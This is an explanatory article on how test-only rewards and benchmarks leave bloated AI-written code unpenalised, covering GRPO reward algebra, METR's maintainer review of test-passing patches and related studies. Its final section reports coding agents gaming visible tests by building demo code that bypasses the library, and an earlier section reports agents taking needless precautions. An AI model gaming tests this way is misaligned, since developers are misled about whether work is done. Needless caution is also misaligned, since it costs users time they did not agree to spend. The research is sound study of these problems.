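# Why test-based scores leave bloated code unpunished, and whether AI code review favours adding code over removing it

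## How AI-written code is scored and reviewed

A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Agents and simpler AI assistants now produce much of the code that software projects receive. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), Miguel de Icaza estimated that about 80% of the changes people send to his open-source terminal library involve AI in some way. This is a guess about one project, though few maintainers would now be surprised by it.

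Projects judge AI-written code mainly by running automated tests, which check whether it behaves as expected, and by having reviewers read it. AI developers rely heavily on tests to train and rank coding agents, and AI tools have recently taken over some of the reviewing. It is an open question whether tests or review discourage code that works but is longer, more repetitive or harder to read than it needs to be.

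### One bug fix, from issue to merge

Django, a Python framework for building websites, has a function that checks a visitor's username and password. Someone reported on the project's public issue tracker that the function queried the database even when the caller had supplied no username, which was wasted work because there was no user to look up.

A developer answered with a patch, a set of line additions and removals that changes a codebase. OpenAI, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reproduced it. It consists of two new lines:

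```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The position of the new lines matters because a project can identify its users by something other than a username, such as an email address. A program may then pass that value to the function as `email` and leave `username` unset. The code just above the new lines copies the value into `username`. If the new lines were two lines higher, they would reject such a call before the copying took place.

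Developers catch such mistakes with unit tests. A unit test is a short program that calls one piece of code with chosen inputs and checks the result. For this fix, a test can call the function without a username and count the database queries. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new. Older tests, which log in in the usual ways, show whether the patch has broken anything that used to work.

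The developer then opens a pull request, which submits the patch for review before it enters the project. A server runs the tests. Other people read the changed lines, comment on them and ask for revisions. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to merge the patch. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace this routine back to the formal inspection meetings that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, by way of patches that open-source developers mailed to one another. Teams use review to find bugs, enforce coding standards, train junior developers and spread knowledge of how the system fits together. Machines played a small role for most of that history. The automated checks of the 2000s could run a test or flag a common error, Kamalı and colleagues write, but "could not suggest a simpler design". A human reader had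 to point out when a patch was needlessly long.

### What a passing test leaves open

A unit test checks whether code behaves as expected. It doesn't measure how many lines the code takes, whether the same logic already exists elsewhere in the project, or whether the next developer will understand it. Two patches that behave the same way on the tested inputs get the same result, even if their code is very different.

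Brand and Denain (2025) warn in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a patch can pass every test in a benchmark task and still introduce bugs that the tests do not cover.

Some tests do constrain how a programmer writes the code, usually by accident. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a new function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so an otherwise working patch that uses a different name fails. When OpenAI audited 138 benchmark tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve, it found tests enforcing specific implementation details in 35.5% of them. This is a flaw, but it has little to do with excess code, because a test that requires a particular name doesn't favour the shorter of two patches that use it.

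### How test results train and rank coding agents

A merged pull request can be turned into a coding task for a model. The issue is the problem, the developer patch (the human-written patch that fixed the issue) is the reference solution, and the tests are the grader. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated this conversion for Alibaba's Qwen models, starting from about 33.3 million pull requests and ending with 807,693 tasks. Each task is graded by a script that reports only pass or fail, and the script must fail on the code before the developer patch and pass on the code after it. The team also rejected scripts that searched the source text for expected phrases instead of running the program, since a patch can contain the right phrases and still be wrong. This rule is sensible for judging correctness, but it also means that the text of the patch is not graded at all.

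Developers use such tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned higher rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a typical setup. The agent works in a sealed environment with no internet connection, issuing commands one at a time and receiving the output of each until it submits a patch. The reward is 1 if the test suite passes and 0 otherwise. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the same pass-or-fail reward as their baseline and have the model attempt each task several times. Under that rule, a two-line patch and a forty-line patch both earn 1 if they pass.

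Not every laboratory trains on tests alone. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Codex* (2025) that it had trained its codex-1 model to match human style and pull-request preferences as well as to run tests until they passed. It described the resulting patches as cleaner than those of its earlier o3 model, but it published no measure of cleanliness and did not explain how it rewarded style.

Benchmarks rank models on the same sort of task. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark, consists of 500 real issues from twelve Python projects, including the one behind the Django fix above. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its patch counts as correct only if it passes both the tests that failed because of the bug and a selection of tests that already passed. The published score is the percentage of issues solved.

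Most of these issues are small. Brand and Denain report that 87% are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings, which restructure code without changing its behaviour. The developer patch changed an average of 5 lines for issues that annotators judged would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and 14 lines for those judged to take 15 minutes to an hour. A model can therefore do very well on the benchmark while rarely being asked to simplify code.

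*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that AI laboratories use these scores to promote new models and companies use them to choose tools. By June 2026, the top scores on SWE-bench Verified were close to the maximum, with R&D World (2026) listing 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI had stopped reporting its own results on the benchmark that February, because many of the remaining tests were faulty and models had seen the solutions during training. It recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of those tasks were also broken. In both cases, OpenAI questioned whether the benchmark measured correctness fairly and did not mention needless code.

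A few newer benchmarks require more than passing tests. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, tests whether models can solve difficult tasks while meeting, in Anthropic's words, "the standards of high-quality production codebases". Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on it, compared with about 80% on SWE-bench Pro, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure how much passing code is badly written.

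### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

An AI review tool gives one or more language models the changed lines of a pull request, some of the surrounding code, and any instructions the project has written down. Anthropic's *Code Review*, for example, runs several agents in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, then checks their findings against what the code does and discards false alarms. A project can steer the tool with two text files, one for general guidance to AI agents and one for instructions that apply only to review. GitHub's Copilot code review can draw on the whole repository for context and also reads the project's instruction files.

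What comes back is mostly comments on particular lines. Anthropic attaches a severity label to each:

- "Important" marks a bug that the author should fix before merging.
- "Nit" marks a minor problem that need not hold up the merge.
- "Pre-existing" marks a bug that was in the codebase before the pull request.

A comment may also include a code suggestion, which replaces specific lines and can be accepted by the author in a few clicks. GitHub reports that Copilot's feedback often includes these. The replacement can be longer than the original, shorter, or empty, which deletes the lines. The format therefore does not favour adding code, so any bias towards adding it must come from the problems the models look for and the fixes they propose.

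People usually make the final decision. Anthropic's tool neither approves nor blocks a pull request. Copilot's reviews do not count as approvals unless the project turns that option on, and GitHub advises users to add a human review. But AI comments can shape a large share of merged code. Anthropic runs its reviewer on nearly every internal pull request, and it reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the share receiving substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%.

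### Excess code and how to measure it

Excess code is code that a developer could remove, or merge with other code, without changing what the program has to do. The Django fix makes a convenient illustration. Here is an invented patch that does the same job as the two lines above:

```python
username_missing = False
if username is None:
    username_missing = True
password_missing = False
if password is None:
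    password_missing = True
if username_missing or password_missing:
    return None
```

Both versions return early in the same cases, so they pass the same tests. The second has six unnecessary lines. On a larger scale, excess code often repeats what a project already has. For example, an agent writes a new function for parsing dates when the project already has one, and every test still passes.

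Researchers put numbers on this in several ways. The simplest is to count lines. Counting statements, the separate instructions in a program, is less sensitive to layout. Duplication measures look for stretches of code that recur in identical or nearly identical form, usually above some minimum length. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a piece of code; for a single function it equals the number of decision points plus one. Treating each version of the fix as a function of its own gives these figures:

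| Measure | Developer's version | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 2 | 8 |
| Statements | 2 | 8 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 2 | 4 |

(Some tools also count each `or` as a decision, which would raise both complexity figures by one.)

None of these numbers measures quality. Nesting conditional expressions to fit several branches on one line can lower the line count while making the code harder to follow. In its sample instructions for Copilot reviews, GitHub asks the tool to focus on readability and avoid such nesting. Some fixes also need more code. The Django patch added two lines and a branch because the missing branch was the bug, so a rule that penalised every increase would have penalised the correct fix.

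Other correct fixes only remove code. Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, used to automatically convert one kind of data table into another. When its developers decided to stop the conversion, their patch deleted seven lines and added none.

The definition also depends on what the program has to do, which is more than the tests check. Suppose the Django tests tried only a missing username. They would still pass if someone deleted the half of the condition that deals with passwords, but that half prevents a pointless database query and should stay. Telling needed code from excess therefore takes some knowledge of what the project is for, which a reviewer can have but counting lines doesn't provide.

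### Why excess code matters

Extra code takes more work to read and change. Every developer who later works on the Django function must check that the eight-line version does nothing that the two-line version would not. If a project has two date parsers and one has a bug, a developer who fixes it may never learn that the other exists.

These arguments are based on how maintenance works, and the effects they describe are harder to measure. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests from coding agents and 5,044 from people in the same open-source projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests. Later fixes add maintenance work, but Barnett counted fixes of every kind and did not separate those that excess code may have caused.

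Kamalı and colleagues argue that AI reduces the effort of writing code but raises both the effort and the stakes of reviewing it, and they call review the "primary control surface" for AI-produced code. Reviewers have limited attention. In an hour, a reviewer can examine two hundred lines more closely than six hundred, so four hundred unnecessary lines make it easier to miss a serious fault in the rest.

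### Two claims to test

A test-only score is a benchmark score or training reward that depends only on whether code passes a set of tests. The claim that such scores don't penalize excess code is therefore close to true by definition. It is harder to establish empirically whether agents trained and ranked this way write more excess code than developers would, and whether that code builds up over successive changes.

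The other claim, that AI reviewers favour adding code, is much less settled. A tool that looks for defects will propose new checks and error handling, often rightly, so finding that most of its suggestions add lines would not be enough to show a bias. Stronger evidence would come from comparing it with human reviewers on similar changes, or from testing it on cases like Astropy's, where the correct answer is a deletion. The most direct evidence would be a count of how often AI reviewers propose a net code reduction, a change that removes more lines or statements than it adds, when one is available. Existing studies mostly measure related things instead.

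## Why a score based only on tests does not punish excess code

A few lines of algebra show that a test-only score is unaffected by excess code. It is harder to tell whether training on that score also leads a model to write more excess code, because that depends on how the model wrote code before training and on what the tests might check.

### Every passing patch earns the same reward

For a task with K tests, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, write the pass-or-fail reward in terms of the K results, each 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail:

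```
reward = 1   if all K results are 1
reward = 0   otherwise
```

The formula does not use the text of the patch, so every passing patch gets the same reward, whatever its length. Very slow code does lose reward, because graders usually stop programs that run too long (the limit in this study was between 10 and 30 seconds).

Training aims to raise the average reward, which for a 0-or-1 reward is the probability that an attempt passes. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that once a model gives only correct answers, this objective is at its maximum however the model divides its attempts among them. A model that always writes the eight-line fix scores the same as one that always writes the two-line fix, so the objective does not push a model from one to the other.

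Most published methods build on this kind of reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a 2026 survey, finds that rewards for code generation are based on functional correctness, and it recommends running the code whenever tests are available.

A score based only on tests also ignores speed. *RLPF* (2026) compares a reward for correctness alone with one that also counts how fast the program runs. Under the correctness reward, 36.6% of the model's correct programs were no faster than the baseline, compared with 15.0% under the combined reward. The comparison used one model and one random seed, so the size of the gap could change, but its direction matches what the algebra predicts for a quality that the reward leaves out.

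### Eight attempts at one task

In a training step with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, the model makes several attempts at the same task. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

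If six of eight patches for one issue pass, the mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433.

```
passing patch:  (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58
failing patch:  (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73
```

If one passing patch has 12 lines and another has 60, both get +0.58.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the general formula. If a share p of the attempts pass, each passing attempt gets √((1−p)/p) and each failing one gets −√(p/(1−p)), so both values depend only on the pass rate.

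If only one of eight patches passes on a hard task, the formula gives that patch an advantage of +2.65. GRPO applies this single advantage to the whole attempt, so if the patch consists of a 12-line solution and 48 lines of clutter, training strongly reinforces all 60 lines. If all eight patches pass on an easy task, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from that task, even if some of its solutions are five times as long as others.

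### Indifference has no direction of its own

Training with a reward that ignores length could leave patches the same length or make them longer or shorter. Predicting which requires looking at the model as it was before training.

Many versions of GRPO penalise moving too far from the starting model. For these versions, Mroueh derives the best possible result of each training round. That result multiplies the starting probability of every passing attempt by one factor and that of every failing attempt by another, so two passing patches keep their original ratio. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) also points this out. If a model wrote the 60-line patch three times as often as the 12-line one before training, it would still do so afterwards, though both would be more common because failing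 patches would be rarer.

Actual training departs from this ideal because each step uses only a small sample of the model's attempts. The more common solution appears in more samples, so it receives more reinforcement and becomes more common still. Lochab and colleagues show that, in their model of GRPO, the expected gap between two correct solutions grows at every step, and grows faster as it widens. A solution that becomes too rare to be sampled gets no reinforcement.

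Li, Galhotra and Cardie simulated this with 300 possible answers, including two groups of correct ones, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 samples. In 832 of 900 runs, one of the correct groups became so rare within 1,000 steps that batches averaged fewer than one example of it. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered in the next 200 updates. When the two groups started equal, chance determined which one dominated. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a different derivation to reach a similar conclusion, that the correct answers the starting model already preferred gain the most.

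If this applies to code, training should exaggerate a model's existing habits, so the model would lose whichever solutions it seldom writes, whether short or long. This is an extrapolation, since these papers study toy simulations and mathematics problems, and none measures the length of patches.

Far more long programs than short ones pass a given set of tests, because anyone can pad a working program in countless ways. This would favour longer code if training wandered at random among the passing programs. In the simulations, though, training narrows towards a few of them, so we can infer little from their number about where it ends up.

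Earlier training may have made models verbose, a habit that later training could exaggerate. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, describes research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns to predict which responses people prefer and then supplies the reward. Much of the improvement in that reward came from longer responses. Kadam considers this a plausible cause of verbose code but notes that the research did not examine code quality. The review also cites a comparison in which models wrote shorter but more complicated code than the reference solutions, so we can't assume that every model starts out verbose on every kind of task.

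### Extra code as insurance

A score that ignores length can also lead to longer code even if the starting model is not wordy. The agent usually cannot see the tests that will decide its reward, so it may gain from adding code to handle cases that the issue never mentions.

Suppose a patch has a 0.80 chance of passing the unseen tests, and adding a guard, a few lines that check for unusual input, raises that chance to 0.85. The guard raises the expected reward by 0.05, and the score does not penalise the extra lines, so the reward favours adding them even if a maintainer would find them pointless.

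GRPO would reinforce the guard without ever comparing two patches for length. If half the attempts in a large group include the guard, the overall pass rate is 0.825 and the standard deviation is 0.38. Attempts with the guard then have an average advantage of (0.85 − 0.825)/0.38, or about +0.07, and those without it average about −0.07. The averages differ because patches with the guard pass more often, although a passing patch gets the same advantage with or without it.

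Chance would hide a difference this small in a group of eight, but over 10,000 attempts of each kind, the difference would be about nine times its standard error. Training runs with hundreds of thousands of tasks can therefore reinforce a general habit of adding guards even when most individual guards make no difference. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states the underlying principle that reasoning patterns that correlate with high reward become more common during training.

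A score based only on tests discourages optional deletions. Suppose an agent notices that a project has two date parsers and could replace them with one. If the tests pass either way, the cleanup does not raise the score. If one such cleanup in fifty breaks a tested behaviour, routinely making them lowers the expected reward by up to 0.02, so the safest policy is to leave both parsers alone.

The choice of training tasks can reinforce this. When a pull request simplifies code without changing its behaviour, the code normally passes the same tests before and after. The Qwen team's rule that a grading script must fail before the developer patch therefore tends to exclude the tasks that would teach a model to simplify. Deletions that change behaviour can still be included. In the Astropy case, a test can check that the automatic conversion no longer happens, so a model is rewarded for the deletion.

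Some developers explicitly tell agents to handle extra inputs as insurance against hidden tests. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the agent to expect inputs well beyond the issue's example "because the hidden tests probe exactly those". The same prompt asks for minimal guards and warns against over-engineering. A score based only on tests can reward the extra robustness but cannot enforce this restraint.

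The insurance argument works only where a guard prevents more test failures than it causes. The figures of 0.80 and 0.85 are invented, and a real guard might help less or do harm. Suppose an agent fixing the Django function adds a check that the username is text. Nobody could then log in to a project that identifies its users by number. The prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* likewise calls a defensive check that rejects a valid case a new bug. Longer patches also contain more places for mistakes, so even a test-only reward favours short ones to some extent.

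Agents take needless precautions. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 pairs of programming tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in a single fact. For example, the repository in one version might show that invalid input cannot reach the code, which makes a guard against it unnecessary. Across eight models, agents took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model and the software running it, even though the relevant fact was available to them. Models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at avoiding these precautions. In a follow-up study with 20 developers, such precautions lowered satisfaction by 1.27 points on a five-point scale.

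These results fit the insurance argument but do not confirm it. The precautions include repeated test runs and unneeded backups as well as added code, so the percentages do not measure excess code. The study also did not compare models trained with different rewards, so the agents could have learned their caution from human-written code or human feedback. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same tasks, some with tests of unusual inputs and some without, and count the guards each copy adds.

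### Response length is a separate matter

The GRPO example left out one step. After computing the advantage, the original algorithm divides it by the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in the response. This creates a length effect unrelated to the reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed this effect and proposed a corrected version of the algorithm called Dr. GRPO.

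Here is the effect on responses of 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, using the advantages from the eight-patch example:

| Result | Advantage | Weight per token, 1,000 tokens | Weight per token, 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | +0.577 | +0.00058 | +0.00012 |
| Fail | −1.732 | −0.00173 | −0.00035 |

Among passing responses, each token in the short one gets five times as much reinforcement as each token in the long one, which favours brevity. Among failures, each token in the long response gets a fifth of the penalty, which favours length. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the overall effect is shorter responses when the model's accuracy is high and longer ones when it is low. The paper describes this effect as minor in GRPO, where the two pressures roughly balance, and stronger in a related algorithm, GSPO.

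Liu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with both the original GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose. With the original GRPO, they kept growing after improvement had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and made wrong answers much shorter. The researchers also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, and found that all five divide by response length, although PPO's formula does not. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains that DAPO, another variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of treating each response separately.

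This complicates the claim that GRPO makes code longer. If a longer patch means a longer response, the original algorithm favours shorter passing patches. The effect is probably small for coding agents, because the response also includes reasoning and commands, so 48 extra lines of code may be a small fraction of the total. Kadam found no study that directly measured whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

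Dr. GRPO removes the division by both length and standard deviation. In the eight-patch example, each passing patch then gets an advantage of +0.25 and each failing one gets −0.75. The 12-line and 60-line patches still get the same advantage.

### A finer test score is still a test score

An all-or-nothing reward gives the model nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. Some developers therefore reward the share of tests passed, so that a program passing 17 of 20 earns 0.85. This score still depends only on test results, so excess code does not lower it if the same tests pass.

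Li, Liu and colleagues compared the all-or-nothing and pass-rate rewards on competition-style Python problems, using three starting models. They trained on 3,521 problems and tested on 403 others. The pass-rate reward sometimes sped up early learning but did not consistently improve the final results. One 7-billion-parameter model solved 40.6% of the test problems on a single attempt after training with the all-or-nothing reward and 40.9% with the pass-rate reward. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 46.4% and 44.2%.

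The researchers traced the problem to partly correct programs. One task asked, for each cell in a grid, for the product of the numbers in all the other cells. A program that multiplied everything together and then divided passed 84% of the tests before the enormous numbers made it too slow. Another program was closer to a full solution but contained a small error and passed fewer tests, so it received a lower pass-rate reward. The team then had another model classify failed attempts. In 116 of the 318 tasks with both near misses and fundamentally wrong approaches, the best-scoring wrong approach passed more tests than the best near miss.

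The finer score changes little for excess code because it is still calculated only from test results. Two programs that pass the same tests earn the same reward whatever their length. The finer score could even strengthen the incentive to add guards as insurance. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a guard that fixes one more test raises the reward only if every other test passes too. Under a pass-rate reward with 20 tests, the same guard adds 0.05 even if other tests fail. This is an inference from the formula. The study measured correctness, not length, and did not cover agents working in large codebases.

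### What leading laboratories disclose

This applies to a model only to the extent that its developer relies on tests. If the reward also includes a judgement of quality or a penalty for each added line, two patches that pass the tests can receive different rewards.

Leading AI laboratories do not publish their full reward functions, so outsiders cannot tell how much the tests count. OpenAI, for instance, gave no formula for the style component of codex-1's training. *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, a later OpenAI announcement, says that GPT-5-Codex trained on large refactorings and code reviews and produces higher-quality code. Ordinary tests are a poor measure of refactoring, because if they already pass, an agent can get a full score by changing nothing. A useful reward for refactoring needs some other signal, but the announcement does not say what OpenAI used.

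Other developers also disclose little. Li, Liu and colleagues wanted to reproduce the test-based reward for Xiaomi's MiMo model but had to approximate it because key details were not public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

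## What happens when test-passing code is judged again

Outsiders cannot inspect most laboratories' rewards, but they can ask maintainers whether they would merge patches that passed a benchmark's tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, did this with SWE-bench Verified. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even after an adjustment for how often they reject human work. Some of the rejected patches had bugs that the tests missed, while others worked but fell short of the project's standards.

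### How METR ran the review

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one from the test runner pytest. The study covered 95 issues from these projects.

The AI patches came from earlier runs by the research group Epoch AI, using five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, and the main comparison uses the 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. As a baseline, they also reviewed 47 developer patches that the projects had already merged.

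METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project without revealing who or what had written it. The maintainers knew only that some patches came from people. Because several models had attempted each issue, a maintainer could see the same issue more than once, but never twice in one round. METR found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient in later rounds.

Maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR made two allowances for the models, removing leftover debugging files from their patches and telling maintainers to ignore missing tests. The usual automated checks could not run on the old copies of the projects, so METR told maintainers that the patches had passed the benchmark's tests and asked them to judge the rest by reading the code.

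### Adjusting for how maintainers treat human patches

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the developer patches, although the projects had merged them all. On average, they rated these patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. METR took 68% as the baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because all the developer patches pass the tests.

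On average, the test score was 34.9 percentage points above the acceptance rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points above it afterwards (with a standard error of 2.7). These two gaps are enough to work out the approximate averages behind them:

```
issues where the patch passed the tests        57.6%
issues where a maintainer accepted the patch   22.7%    gap: 34.9 points
accepted, adjusted: 22.7 / 0.68                33.4%    gap: 24.2 points
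```

Maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the developer patches. Measured against the developer rate, about four in ten of the passing AI patches fall short, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error bars leave out. Moving the baseline up or down by 7 points would put the gap between about 20 and 27 points. The gap would disappear only if the true baseline were as low as 39%. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the developer patches, which would raise the baseline and exaggerate the gap.

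METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failing patches for 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues, and correcting for this rate barely changed the results. The models' scores also still fell by roughly half under a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

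The gap appeared in all three projects. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap may reflect that person's standards.

### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

Maintainers chose among three main reasons for a rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch did not resolve the issue, or had bugs.
- **Broken code elsewhere:** the patch damaged another part of the project.
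- **Code quality:** the patch was verbose, ignored the project's conventions or had similar faults.

Only the last of these concerns how the code is written. The first two are functional failures that the tests should ideally have caught, so the 24-point gap does not measure bad style alone. Verbosity is only one of several quality problems, and METR did not count it separately. We therefore cannot tell from the study how many of the rejected patches maintainers would have accepted if the code had been shorter.

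The mix of reasons for failure varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many issues that had previously failed the tests failed only on quality, and the share that maintainers accepted rose little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly by writing better code, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. Quality can improve from one model to the next, though the study's results can't show what in the training was responsible.

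### A weaker result about the trend

If models were learning to pass tests faster than they were learning to write acceptable code, the gap should widen over time. METR found some evidence of this. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, the trend was the opposite. METR calls the evidence weak, which seems right with only five models.

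A LessWrong post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, reported that a constant acceptance rate fitted the same METR results better than a gentle rise did, and inferred that models had not become better programmers for over a year. One commenter objected that the models METR tested were not consistently flagships. Five data points are too few to establish either a plateau or a widening gap.

METR also cautions that its main result comes from giving each model one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, so it does not describe the gap as a fundamental limit on what models can do. It tested one benchmark with one agent setup, and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lack of automated checks also made the reviews less realistic.

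Maintainers make mistakes too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged patches that coding agents wrote to make programs faster. Eighteen met the study's standard for a real improvement, but nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. A maintainer's approval is better evidence of acceptable code than a passing test, but it doesn't guarantee that the code works as intended.

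### An earlier study and one needlessly long function

METR had tried a smaller version of this comparison seven months earlier, in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. It passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches, each for a different issue, and judged none ready to merge.

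Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and three had formatting or similar errors. Two had other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code, and one had a functional fault that the tests missed. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the issues. They describe these estimates as very rough.

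The earlier result looks harsher than the later one partly because the standard was higher. The reviewers expected agents to write tests, which the 2026 study did not require. The tasks were also much larger, with developer patches averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later sample. The reviewers were not maintainers, and they knew that the patches came from an AI system. The 2026 study is the better guide to what maintainers would merge, but the earlier one published some of the code, which shows what a needlessly long patch looked like.

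One stdlib task asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting characters such as emoji, which may be stored as several units. The agent's code did what the developers' 26 tests required. METR judged it functionally identical to the developer's version but more verbose. The agent's version was 63 lines long and the developer's was 41, excluding comments and blank lines.

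Some of the difference comes from three input type checks that METR considered redundant. The agent also wrote its own helper to find where each character ends, instead of calling the project's existing function for counting characters. Another three lines can never do anything, because the code sets `count` to the length of a list plus one and then checks whether it is zero. METR estimated that the whole patch needed 15 minutes of repairs.

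The agent's code was not always too long. In a Hypothesis task, its core change was shorter than the developer's because it left out a step that looks up settings registered by the user. The change failed two tests as a result, but a reviewer who looked only at line count would have preferred it.

### What happens when agents can run the tests

In both METR studies, the agents did not see the tests used to score them. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) examined what agents do when they can run the scoring tests while they work.

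The three Microsoft researchers gave agents a working data table built with React, a toolkit for web interfaces, and had them rebuild it as a reusable library in Angular, a rival toolkit. A set of 222 tests checked how the table behaved in a browser. Since a library does nothing until a program uses it, the tests ran on a small demo page that was supposed to call the library.

Two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, each ran three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In the first condition, the agents had no access to the tests. In the second, they could run the tests but were told to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, they could run the tests without that warning and had looser instructions overall. Agents with access saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

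Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo in each run used the library or contained its own version of four features: row selection, sorting, column resizing, and keyboard navigation. The last column below totals the three runs in each condition, so it is out of 12.

| Model | Access to tests | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Features where the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
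| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 10 |

The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them, and it produced a real library. The other 11 runs with access each passed at least 221 tests, but in seven of them the demo did some of the library's work. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library.

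Of the 20 bypassed features, eight had no working version in the library. The other 12 were implemented in both the library and the demo. The researchers confirmed this by disabling the library's version and running the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed after the same change.

These duplicates are a clear example of excess code, and they did not lower the score. The tests also did not reveal that the program was running the wrong copy. A developer who installed the library would get code that the tests had never run.

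However, access to the tests did not always lead to more code. One Claude agent planned to look at the tests to find "the minimum implementation needed". All three Claude runs without access included a file for publishing the library and at least ten files of their own tests, while none of the six with access included either. The agents tended to neglect whatever the tests didn't check, and could leave out useful work as well as duplicate it.

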